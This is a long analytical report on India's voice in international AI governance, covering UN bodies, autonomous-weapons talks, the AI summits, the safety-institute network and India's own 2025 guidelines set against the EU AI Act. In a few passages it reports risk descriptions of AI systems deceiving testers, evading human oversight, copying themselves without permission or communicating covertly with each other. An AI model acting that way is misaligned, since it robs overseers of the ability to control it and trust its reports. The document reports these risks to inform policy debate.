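# India in international AI governance: where it has a voice in setting limits on AI, and where it does not

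## What is being negotiated, where, and how to measure a country's voice

International AI governance is the set of talks, institutions and agreements through which governments try to set common terms for AI. It has no central treaty or organisation. Since 2023, governments have negotiated at summits, at the United Nations, in smaller groupings and in direct talks between the United States and China. India takes part in many of these forums. It has hosted a global AI summit, it votes at the UN, and in 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on AI and technology supply chains. But it has no place in some of the talks that matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time.

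### Four examples of a guardrail

A guardrail is an agreed limit on how companies and governments build, test, release or use AI. Some are laws and others are promises.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, in effect since 2 August 2025, places a testing duty on developers, who must look for dangerous behaviour in their own models. The duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough, or widely enough used, that their failures could spread across the EU market. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

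The article also requires developers to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models. Governments can similarly agree to tell each other about dangerous AI events through an incident channel. Washington and Beijing agreed to set one up in September 2026.

The nearest American example of a release condition is an executive order of 2 June 2026. Under the order, participating developers give the US government up to 30 days of access to a new frontier model before its public release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). A stricter condition would forbid release until the model had passed a test.

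A weapons rule limits what armed forces may do with AI. The main proposal covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but governments are still arguing over whether to write a treaty.

The EU's Act and the American order each come from a single jurisdiction, and India had no part in drafting either. Both still apply to companies whose models Indians use. A country's voice in international forums therefore only partly explains whose rules affect it.

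### Where governments negotiate

All 193 UN member states, including India, have a seat and a vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly's resolutions carry political weight but do not bind governments. It prefers to act without a vote, as it did in August 2025 when it created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When members cannot agree, it can hold a vote. It appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

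The UN General Assembly gave the panel and the Dialogue little power. Its Resolution 79/325 (2025), *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* of the two bodies, calls for a "non-prescriptive" annual report from the panel. The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year and produces a summary. Two co-chairs, who in 2026 were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, choose the main topics and draft the summary. The resolution also excludes military matters from the work of both bodies.

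Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties, including India. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers kept the parties from opening treaty negotiations in November 2026. Yet campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The parties agreed to two more years of drafting without deciding whether the result will be binding. If they adopt a CCW protocol, it would bind the states that accept it.

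Unlike the UN's universal bodies, the Security Council has only fifteen members, five of them with a veto, and it can bind every country. India is not a member in 2026, but Pakistan is, and its foreign minister spoke at a Council meeting in September where the heads of the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments to write shared rules. Roytburg (2026) describes the meeting in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

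Open summits have no standing membership. The host government invites whom it likes, usually widely, and companies attend too. The series began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi. Each summit ends with a non-binding statement that governments can choose whether to sign. The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement. Ajey Lele, an Indian researcher, wrote in The Wire that governments arrive with their red lines already drawn, and that any consensus is mostly the product of earlier alignment. If he is right, a country's attendance at a summit is weak evidence that it shaped the result.

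Some of the international bodies that work on AI choose their own members. IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, a survey by a defence think tank in New Delhi, reports that in 2019 the OECD adopted the first intergovernmental agreement specifically on AI. India does not belong to the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies. The same survey lists ten countries and the EU as founders of the international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test AI models and study their risks. India is not among them. The G7, seven rich democracies, brought India to its June 2026 summit as an invited partner, along with Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt. Tanner and colleagues write that France, the host, involved these partners throughout the discussions. The summit's nine declarations were still the work of the G7 leaders.

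India also belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, which left China out, and to Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories after its June 2026 meeting. China has set up its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). In July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai.

Members of a club generally negotiate its texts among themselves, and a country that joins late accepts wording that others chose. Most of these texts, such as the Pax Silica declaration, are non-binding. The main exception is the EU, whose members together make laws that apply to any company selling a model in their market, wherever it is based.

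The narrowest forum is the direct talks between the United States and China. The two governments admit nobody else, decide only what both accept, and publish what they choose. After their September 2026 summit, each issued its own account of the agreement on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which differ even in their terms, with the White House writing of "super intelligence" and Beijing of AI. These are political commitments and not a treaty. But the two countries hold most of the world's compute, the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. The UN's scientific panel put the American share of computing power among the 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. An understanding between them could therefore change how companies build frontier models even if no other government signed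 it.

### Five degrees of voice

"Influence" is too vague for comparing forums this different, so the scale below separates what a country is allowed to do from what it manages to change. Each level requires different evidence.

| Degree of voice | What the country can do | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| No seat | Learn the result when others publish it | Its absence from the list of participants |
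| A seat | Attend and speak | A delegation, a statement on the record |
| Influence on the agenda | Get a subject onto the programme, or keep one off | A topic that appears after its proposal; its role as host or chair |
| Influence on the text | Change the wording of what others adopt | Successive drafts; negotiators' accounts |
| Power to block | Stop a decision by objecting | A veto or a consensus rule |

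A country can take full part in a negotiation and still have little influence on the text, as an invented case shows. Suppose twelve governments meet to agree on how to report serious AI accidents. Officials from the three countries that are home to the large developers have already been exchanging drafts for four months. Their draft sends accident reports to any government with its own testing institute. Another country, Taravia, is a full participant but has no such institute. Its minister asks that reports also go to any government whose citizens were harmed. The chair mentions the request in the summary but puts the draft to the meeting unchanged. Taravia signs because it would learn even less outside the agreement.

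Taravia had a seat, made a speech and signed the document, but its participation did not change the text. Had the meeting worked by consensus, Taravia could also have blocked the document, though it might well have signed anyway, because using a veto is politically difficult for a small country. The levels of the scale therefore do not always build on one another. A government can hold a veto without having drafted any of the text, and a host can fill the programme with the subjects it prefers while others write the conclusions.

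Influence on the text is the hardest degree of voice to prove, because drafts often stay private and many other countries may have wanted the same result. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the first UN Dialogue, governments were the only group of participants to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. If a UN document then emphasizes capacity-building, it will match what India wants, but that alone would not show that India influenced it.

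Any assessment of a country's voice also has to consider what the forum can do, because a large say in a two-day discussion may be worth less than a small say in a body that makes law.

### Excluded, or unwilling to join

A country may have no seat at a negotiation because nobody offered it one or because it turned one down. These cases need different explanations and, if one thinks a remedy is due, different remedies.

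India is excluded from the US-China talks because they are bilateral, and nothing it could sign or promise would get it in. Nobody shut India out of WAICO, which it declined to join. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article, treats India's absence from the organisation as New Delhi's own decision, and a risky one, since it could leave India isolated while others set norms, though that risk is open to dispute.

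Many cases fall between these. A club may set an entry condition that a country could meet with some effort, such as having an institute that can test models. If the country never makes the effort, it is unclear whether it was excluded. It helps to ask whether anyone made an offer, what joining would have required, and whether the country tried to join. Often the public record is enough to answer only one of these questions, and then we can say only that the country was "absent".

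### How India approaches the subject

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads AI policy at home, and the Ministry of External Affairs represents India abroad. Kirti Vardhan Singh, minister of state for external affairs, led the delegation to the first UN Dialogue in July 2026, according to ANI's *India Leads at UN's First Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), and the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, spoke about AI at the General Assembly that September. The ministries' roles overlap, since MeitY also organised the New Delhi summit, a diplomatic event.

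Strategic autonomy, India's policy of working with rival powers without binding itself to any bloc, underlies both. India sits in BRICS with China and Russia, and in technology coalitions with the United States and its allies. Constantino Xavier, in *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, calls this a hedging strategy, rational for a country protective of its sovereignty but damaging to its standing as a leader on norms. Xavier adds that India has long insisted that global standards be written with its full participation and that of the wider Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. These positions are in tension, because a government that wants to help write rules but is reluctant to be bound by them will find some forums harder to enter.

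Indian officials also tend to raise access and development before risk. In Geneva, Singh endorsed human oversight and the prevention of misuse, but argued that the Global South must close its "glaring capacity gaps" before it can take a meaningful part in governance, as IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reported. Jaishankar told the General Assembly that countries should be free to create their own AI models in line with national priorities, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026).

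The distribution of computing power explains much of this. If the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI machines, limits on frontier models restrict companies of a kind India does not have. But India can lose access to foreign AI. *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands* (Seth, 2026) reports that in June 2026, after American restrictions on Anthropic's models, the Indian government said Washington had pledged continued access. Xavier describes a deeper worry in New Delhi that others will use new technologies to preserve the present international order and keep rising powers from growing. Pakistan, India's rival on most questions, voiced a similar worry when it told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

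It is fair to object that dangerous behaviour in a frontier model can hurt people in countries that did not build it, and that a government that raises access first may leave the safety provisions to others. India can hold its position and still care about both access and safety, but the position affects which provisions its diplomats spend their time on.

India has hosted a global summit, sat with the G7 as a partner and backed several declarations. In November 2026 it signed another, the US-led San Francisco Declaration, which covers semiconductors, minerals, energy and manufacturing, according to Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). These are needed to build AI, but signing the declaration gives a country no say over how anyone tests or releases a model. Vashistha (2026) argued the same month, in *America, China, and the Costs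 of the Bipolar AI Race*, that the rest of the world has little say on those questions. Xavier wrote that a grand bargain between Washington and Beijing on technology would be New Delhi's "worst nightmare", and the two governments now have a dialogue on AI without India. In the CCW, however, where governments are deciding whether to restrict autonomous weapons, India's objection would count as much as America's.

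## India's own rules for advanced AI models

India has no law specifically for frontier models. Its regulators apply existing laws to the ways people use AI, and MeitY asks developers to take further precautions voluntarily. Indian diplomats negotiating over testing or incident reporting therefore have no domestic requirement to offer as an example, and they represent a government whose written policy puts innovation ahead of caution. That policy is not fully settled, since MeitY briefly demanded permission before release in 2024 and announced in July 2026 that it would start drafting a law.

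### Two weeks of permission in 2024

In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that mentioned the "regulation of high-risk AI systems" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). After almost a year of quiet, the ministry issued an advisory in March 2024, effective immediately, that directed companies to get the government's permission before deploying certain AI models in India and to take steps against algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes.

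The permission rule covered "unreliable" models, which could describe any language model, since all of them make mistakes. Companies protested, and MeitY dropped the requirement about two weeks later, according to *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026), an opinion article that argues for an Indian AI act. During those two weeks, India had, on paper, a stricter condition on release than the European Union has now, because the EU's testing duty does not require developers to wait for a regulator's approval.

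### The guidelines of November 2025

MeitY's current policy is the India AI Governance Guidelines. The Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, announced their release on 5 November 2025. Some later accounts, including Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), date the release to 2026. The confusion may come from a backgrounder on the guidelines that the Press Information Bureau (2026) issued on 15 February, the month of the New Delhi summit.

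A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, wrote the text after MeitY had received more than 2,500 submissions on an earlier draft. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) open with seven principles, or sutras, which the committee adapted from a report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India:

- Trust is the Foundation: without trust, people will not adopt AI at scale.
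- People First: humans should keep final control over AI systems as far as possible.
- Innovation over Restraint: other things being equal, responsible innovation comes before "cautionary restraint".
- Fairness and Equity: developers should design and test systems so that they do not discriminate.
- Accountability: responsibility should depend on an organisation's function, the risk of harm and the care it was expected to take.
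- Understandable by Design: users and regulators should get clear explanations, where these are technically feasible.
- Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: systems should detect anomalies, give early warning of harm and use resources sparingly.

Under the third principle, a regulator should favour release when other things are equal. The committee did not explain how to decide when they are not, as is usual with a powerful new model.

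The committee said that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed", given its assessment of the risks at that stage. It preferred to let each sector's regulator govern the applications of AI and to leave the underlying technology unregulated. Several existing laws cover common harms. Someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person can be prosecuted under the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the criminal code. The data protection act governs training on personal data without consent, and consumer law covers false claims about an AI product.

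The committee did find gaps. The Information Technology Act shields "intermediaries" from liability for unlawful material that other people post, a protection known as safe harbour. The Act defines intermediaries broadly enough to include search engines and cyber cafes, but its drafters did not have chatbots in mind. The committee doubted that safe harbour covered many systems that generate content themselves, and asked the government to amend the Act.

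It also proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across ministries, an expert committee to advise the group, and a larger role for the existing AI safety institute. The government's principal scientific adviser would chair the group, which would include the foreign ministry and oversee India's position on AI governance. The committee would brief the group on diplomacy as well as risk.

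In April 2026 the government set up a version of this called the AI Governance and Economic Group, according to Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. AskFuzz's *India develops well calibrated AI law framework*, a digest of Indian news reports, says that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs the group, and that MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, chairs the expert committee, whose members include industry associations such as Nasscom. If that is right, the ministry charged with promoting the AI industry also leads both bodies that advise on restraining it.

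### Severe risks, testing and incidents

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* list six kinds of risk: malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security. The Indian committee used "systemic" to mean disruption to the AI supply chain through market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation, which differs from the European meaning. Such disruption is a concern for India because it buys its most advanced AI from abroad.

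In a short passage on loss of control, the committee warned that advanced systems might create covert ways to communicate with each other, and that AI systems can develop in ways that are hard to predict. Its main remedy was human review at critical decision points, so that a person can override an output before it does harm. Where machines act too fast for that, as in high-speed trading, it suggested circuit breakers and automatic limits. It also wanted regular monitoring, testing and audit trails, especially in critical sectors.

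These precautions are sensible for a bank or a power company that uses AI, but they suit a developer less well. A model can behave dangerously on the developer's servers before any customer has it, so human review by the customer would come too late.

The guidelines do not require testing before a model is released. The committee wanted the safety institute to test and evaluate systems, and it asked companies to publish transparency reports on the risk of harm in India. These reports could include adversarial test results. But the committee advised regulators to avoid "mandatory approvals" and licensing conditions unless they were necessary. It also favoured sandboxes, controlled settings where companies can try out new systems with some legal immunity if they publish what they tested and which risks they saw.

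Incident reporting would be voluntary too. The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents that collects reports from companies, public bodies and individuals, and draws on smaller databases run by sector regulators. Reports would be confidential, and organisations would not be penalised for what they disclose. This design is reasonable because fear of punishment is a common reason to hide a failure, but the companies with the most to hide can still choose not to report. The action plan puts the working database in the "medium term" without naming a year.

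Cybersecurity is an exception. Directions issued in 2022 require organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours to CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, and to keep their logs for 180 days. The committee pointed out that these rules cover AI systems built into cloud platforms, financial services and critical infrastructure. Organisations could therefore have to report a break-in by an AI agent, but they would not have to report that a model had deceived its testers.

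The guidelines leave out most of what a rule for frontier models would need. They do not define a frontier model or set a threshold of capability or compute above which extra precautions apply. They do not require anyone to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Their examples under malicious use and national security include deepfakes, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, but not help with making biological or chemical weapons, a standard item in the safety testing of frontier models.

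### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

The government had already established the IndiaAI Safety Institute when the guidelines came out. The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the national programme that also subsidises computing power and Indian models. The committee suggested a hub-and-spoke structure, with a central secretariat for research, drafting and training. It wanted the institute to test systems, draft standards, study emerging risks, advise regulators and companies, and represent India in the international network of safety institutes. The committee asked the government for "adequate resources" but did not specify a budget or staff numbers.

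In July 2026 the government told Parliament which projects the Mission's safety programme was funding. Nadkarni counts thirteen, on subjects including bias, explainability, privacy, deepfake detection and risk assessment. These suit a country with many languages and a serious deepfake problem. Most of them concern harms from AI already in use, and work such as deepfake detection does not help the government assess whether a forthcoming model could help someone attack a power grid.

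To find that out before release, the institute would need the developer to give it access. The guidelines don't let it demand access, so it would need an agreement with the company or another law. The American arrangement of June 2026 is also voluntary, but the United States has more bargaining power than India because most of the companies concerned are based there and have strong reasons to keep its government content.

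### From "not needed" to a delayed consultation

India's first binding rules specific to AI came in February 2026, when the government amended its IT Rules to regulate synthetic content. Platforms must take down such content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). They must also label permitted AI-generated content and attach traceable metadata. Platforms that fail to comply lose their safe harbour, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

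Whether a chatbot company counts as an intermediary under these rules is still unclear. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told Parliament on 29 July that it depends on the service and what it does.

By then the government was moving towards a separate law. Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that in April the new governance group was preparing to press for a single legal framework that would include developers of large language models. In June, Anshu (2026) reported in Business Standard's Hindi edition that a bill might reach Parliament within the year. On 3 July, eight months after a separate law had been considered unnecessary, Krishnan said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". Six days later he announced that consultations and drafting would begin.

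Officials have discussed using the law to set out a risk framework that companies would have to follow before they launch new AI services in India (Ojha, 2026, *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी!*, in Hindi). The law may also limit safe harbour for developers. AskFuzz quotes an unnamed official who rejected the argument that companies only provide a tool and so are not responsible for what it generates. Officials have also said they do not want to copy either the EU's detailed act or the lighter approach that the United States first took.

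Some sector regulators have already acted. In early June the Reserve Bank gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of the gaps in their defences against cyber risks from frontier AI, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. The order is one of the few Indian measures aimed at frontier models by name. It requires banks to prepare for what a model can do, but the model's developer does not have to give them test results. The telecom regulator published draft guidelines on responsible AI on 30 October, according to *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026).

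In September, incidents involving AI agents revived calls for binding oversight and independent testing, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026). On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, focused mainly on safety. He spoke longest about deepfakes, and said that industry must take primary responsibility for the risks. He also called for a "techno-legal solution", which in Indian policy means building a legal requirement into the software. One example is a watermark that identifies AI-generated video. On 23 October he said the risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

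On 6 December 2026, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry had attributed the paper's delay to developments in advanced AI models, amid international concern about AI and encryption. The reason is understandable, but it could apply every month from now on. Because the consultation is still to come, a bill in 2026 no longer looks feasible.

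### A frontier developer's duties in the EU and in India

The table compares a company's obligations when it offers a frontier model in each jurisdiction. The European entries come from the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Indian entries from the guidelines, the cybersecurity directions and the IT Rules.

| Item | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations of training compute; the developer must notify the Commission | No separate category and no notification |
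| Permission before release | Not required | Not required since March 2024 |
| Testing | Binding: standardised evaluation, including adversarial testing | Voluntary; regulators may set conditions for particular uses |
| Severe risks | Binding: assess and mitigate systemic risks | Recommended: human oversight, monitoring and automatic limits |
| Serious incidents | Binding: document and report to the AI Office without undue delay | Voluntary reports to a planned database; binding six-hour reports for cyber incidents |
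| Security of the model | Binding: adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | General cybersecurity rules only |
| Documentation | Binding: technical documentation for the AI Office on request, and information for companies that build on the model | Recommended transparency reports |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the guidelines; intermediaries that break the IT Rules lose safe harbour |

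India's AI guidelines have no legal force, so they do not by themselves prohibit anything. Prasada has argued that they do not allow the unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI, as ANI's *India AI governance guidelines* reported. That is true in the sense that a regulator can restrict a risky use under its own statute. For instance, the Reserve Bank could stop a bank from using a model to decide on loans.

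India gets some benefit from European law. A developer that sells the same model in both markets has to test it for the EU, and Indian users get the tested version. But the developer reports incidents to the EU's AI Office, not to MeitY. European testing is also aimed at European harms, so it may miss a failure that appears only in Tamil or one that affects India's digital payment system.

### Light rules or a binding law

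India's first reason for light rules is growth. The committee wanted AI to raise productivity and reach farms, clinics and schools, and it feared that heavy compliance requirements would slow this. A newspaper report on the launch, *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), describes the resulting guidelines as "hands-off". The committee also admitted that Indian regulators have limited capacity, and it expected voluntary measures to provide evidence for binding rules later.

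The second reason is that India has no frontier developer of its own. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the government's Economic Survey, describes frontier development as limited to a small set of firms with the necessary capital, computing power and data. An Indian testing requirement would therefore apply almost entirely to foreign companies. To enforce it, the government would have to be willing to block a model from the Indian market, and Indian startups that had built products on that model would suffer first.

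Pattanaik argues the opposite, and first criticises how India makes its rules. A single ministry issues most of them under an act from 2000, without a vote in Parliament, so it can introduce and withdraw them quickly, as with the 2024 advisory. He also objects that the rules bind companies far more than the state. In Telangana, a government computer system wrongly matched a widow's late husband to a car owner with a similar name, and officials stopped her subsidised rice. No law required anyone to check the decision or explain it to her.

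That case supports a law on government use of AI, not one on frontier models. The better argument for a frontier-model law is that existing laws mostly work after a harm, once somebody can identify the victim and the offender. If a model can help thousands of people break into computer systems, it is more useful to find that out before its release.

India's lack of a frontier developer can also be an argument for a law. If Parliament set a threshold as high as the EU's, the law would exempt nearly every Indian startup, and most of the growth argument would no longer apply. Enforcing rules against foreign companies would still be difficult, but India could begin by requesting documents that take developers little extra work to provide, such as copies of the evaluations and incident reports they already prepare for Brussels. The framework that Ojha describes would instead apply to any company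 launching a new AI service in India, so it could burden small firms without requiring anything extra of the developers whose models pose the gravest risks.

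## The first safety summits and the clubs India did not join

India was in a stronger position in 2023 than its later absences suggest. It chaired the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, and in September the leaders adopted a declaration in New Delhi with a paragraph on AI. They reaffirmed the AI principles the G20 had endorsed in 2019, which are similar to the OECD's, as IDSA recounts. They also promised a "pro-innovation" approach that "maximizes the benefits and takes into account the risks". The G20 decides by consensus and its chair runs the drafting, so India had about as much formal power there as any country can have. But it spent most of its effort on digital public infrastructure, such as state-backed identity and payment systems, and the declaration did not cover limits on frontier models.

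### Six texts from three summits

Less than two months later, Britain opened the first summit on frontier models at Bletchley Park. Between then and February 2025, governments issued six main texts at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. None was binding, and India joined three of them.

| Text | Governments behind it | India |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Yes |
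| Bletchley statement on safety testing, November 2023 | Ten countries and the EU, with ten companies | No |
| Seoul Declaration by leaders, May 2024 | The same ten countries and the EU | No |
| Seoul Statement of Intent on safety science, May 2024 | The same ten countries and the EU | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | More than 50 countries and the European Commission | Yes |

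*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, lists India among the countries represented. These governments agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to study the risks together while each country made its own policy.

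Parts of the declaration suited India well. The governments supported helping developing countries build AI capacity, and they recommended regulation that "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks", almost word for word what the G20 leaders had adopted in New Delhi. India may have helped to write that recommendation, but Britain had at least as much reason to. Britain is also a G20 member, it hosted the summit, and in March 2023 it had put "pro-innovation" in the title of its policy paper on AI regulation.

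The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a shared scientific report on the risks of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads this work, now called the International AI Safety Report. India was represented from the start by Balaraman Ravindran, its nominee to the report's advisory panel, who later chaired the committee behind India's AI guidelines.

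India was not part of the smaller session on testing on the second day, where the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, South Korea and Singapore met with ten AI companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that they agreed developers and governments should assess frontier models before and after release. Each government would promote outside evaluations of the models developed in its own country, and together they would work towards shared methods and, in time, shared standards.

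The group also planned to share test results, when it was safe, with countries where a model would be deployed. India is one of those countries, so it might receive results from tests that others had designed. The statement did not set out how a government could request the results.

Most of the countries in the session had no frontier developer, so India's lack of one doesn't explain why it was left out. The companies were American except for Mistral AI in France and Google DeepMind in London. The governments wrote that they would work with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", and the interests seem to have mattered more than the capabilities.

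The hosts of the Seoul summit in May 2024 kept the two levels. The leaders of the same ten countries and the EU met virtually on the first day, and a larger group of ministers met on the second. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the three resulting texts. In their declaration, the leaders backed AI safety institutes and noted safety commitments by AI companies. In the annexed statement on safety science, they said they aimed to build "an international network among key partners". Its members might exchange information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor incidents and create tests together.

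India signed only the ministerial statement, but that statement was more specific than the leaders' declaration about what could go wrong. The ministers described two severe risks. A model might help non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

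By signing the ministerial statement in 2024, India accepted that AI help with biological weapons is a danger to test for, although its own guidelines of November 2025 do not mention it. China had joined the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign this statement, so here India went further than China towards the Western position on safety. The ministers also asked for testing methods that take account of different languages and cultures. India would have wanted this, but so would Kenya and Indonesia, which also signed.

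It is less clear whether India had the chance to join the leaders. Singapore's prime minister attended at the invitation of the Korean and British hosts, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024). CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that the hosts followed the Bletchley invitation list and invited China only to the ministers' meeting. The official texts list those who took part, but not those who turned down an invitation. India's general election could explain a prime minister's absence in May 2024, but it cannot explain why the same countries met without India in November 2023, so it is more likely that nobody offered India a place.

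### Paris, with India as co-chair

India's role changed in February 2025, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris with French President Emmanuel Macron. France had already decided to add jobs, investment and public benefit to the programme of a summit series that had first focused on dangerous models. IDSA says France steered the summit away from safety. Modi supported the change. He called for global standards that reduce risk, but said that governance should also encourage innovation and give the Global South equitable access to AI.

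Those priorities match the Paris statement, whose signatories promised inclusive and sustainable AI and help for developing countries, but France wanted much the same. The Council of the European Union's copy, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is dated three days before the summit opened. It already named India as co-chair and contained a text ready for adoption, so any Indian changes would have come earlier, in private.

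India and China both signed the statement, but the United States and Britain did not, Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reported. IDSA infers that the United States declined because it opposed excessive regulation, which the vice-president attacked in his Paris speech. Britain objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with the harder questions of national security.

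The Paris summit did not produce the thresholds that ministers had hoped for at Seoul. France, as the host, bears most of the responsibility, but India had signed the Seoul text and was now co-chair, so it was in a better position than most countries to insist on thresholds. IDSA found that the Paris statement gave only "weak recognition" to AI safety. That was a drawback of the broader agenda, even if the agenda was fairer to countries that had been left out of the earlier leaders' sessions.

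India hosted the next summit alone. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the series still has no secretariat and that nobody formally checks whether governments keep their promises. Switzerland will host in 2027. Because each host has so much control over the programme, India's influence on the agenda may not last beyond its own summit.

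### The network of safety institutes

The network proposed at Seoul began work in November 2024. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. IDSA's list of founders is instead the list of governments that signed the Seoul statement, so it includes Germany and Italy, which are not separate members, and omits Kenya, which did not sign.

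Kenya's membership is relevant to India's absence because it shows that the network, though plainly selective, was not closed to the Global South. Kenya is a developing country with no frontier developer, and it had no place in either leaders' session.

When the network began, India was still debating whether to have a safety institute. According to Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, supporters thought an Indian institute would give the government technical skills it lacked, encourage other developing countries to follow, and keep richer states from dominating the work on global norms. Sceptics in industry and government expected another layer of bureaucracy, and some suspected that India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to. Chaudhuri, then director of the think tank Carnegie India, suggested as a compromise a centre that would offer cheap compute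 and laboratories to researchers from many countries and leave regulation to the ministries.

The government set up the IndiaAI Safety Institute, but its status is unclear. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, said the programme would fund more safety projects following the institute's formal constitution. The wording does not make clear whether the institute had already been formally constituted. At the same event, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark".

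Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models, are central to the network's work. Its members have also run joint tests. In one, led by Singapore's institute, they tested two openly available models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts on subjects such as privacy, crime and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. One of the languages was Telugu, which more than 80 million Indians speak. India can therefore benefit from the network's work without being a member, but it does not choose the languages or decide what counts as a harmful answer.

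In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety" and describes narrower, technical work. The change should make membership easier for India to accept, since one objection Chaudhuri recorded was that safety institutes were really regulators.

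The network remains political, though. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US member institute, said the institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, including those planned around the New Delhi summit. In July 2026 the members completed their first guidance on best practice, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper logs. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), says the guidance builds most notably on an American document. Indian evaluators are free to use the public guidance, but India was not among the members that agreed on it.

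The membership was unchanged in July 2026, so India was still not a member. AISI does not mention observers, so Indian officials may attend some meetings informally. The announcements do not show whether India has applied. It has at least shown interest, because its 2025 guidelines call for the institute to represent India in the network.

### The G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe

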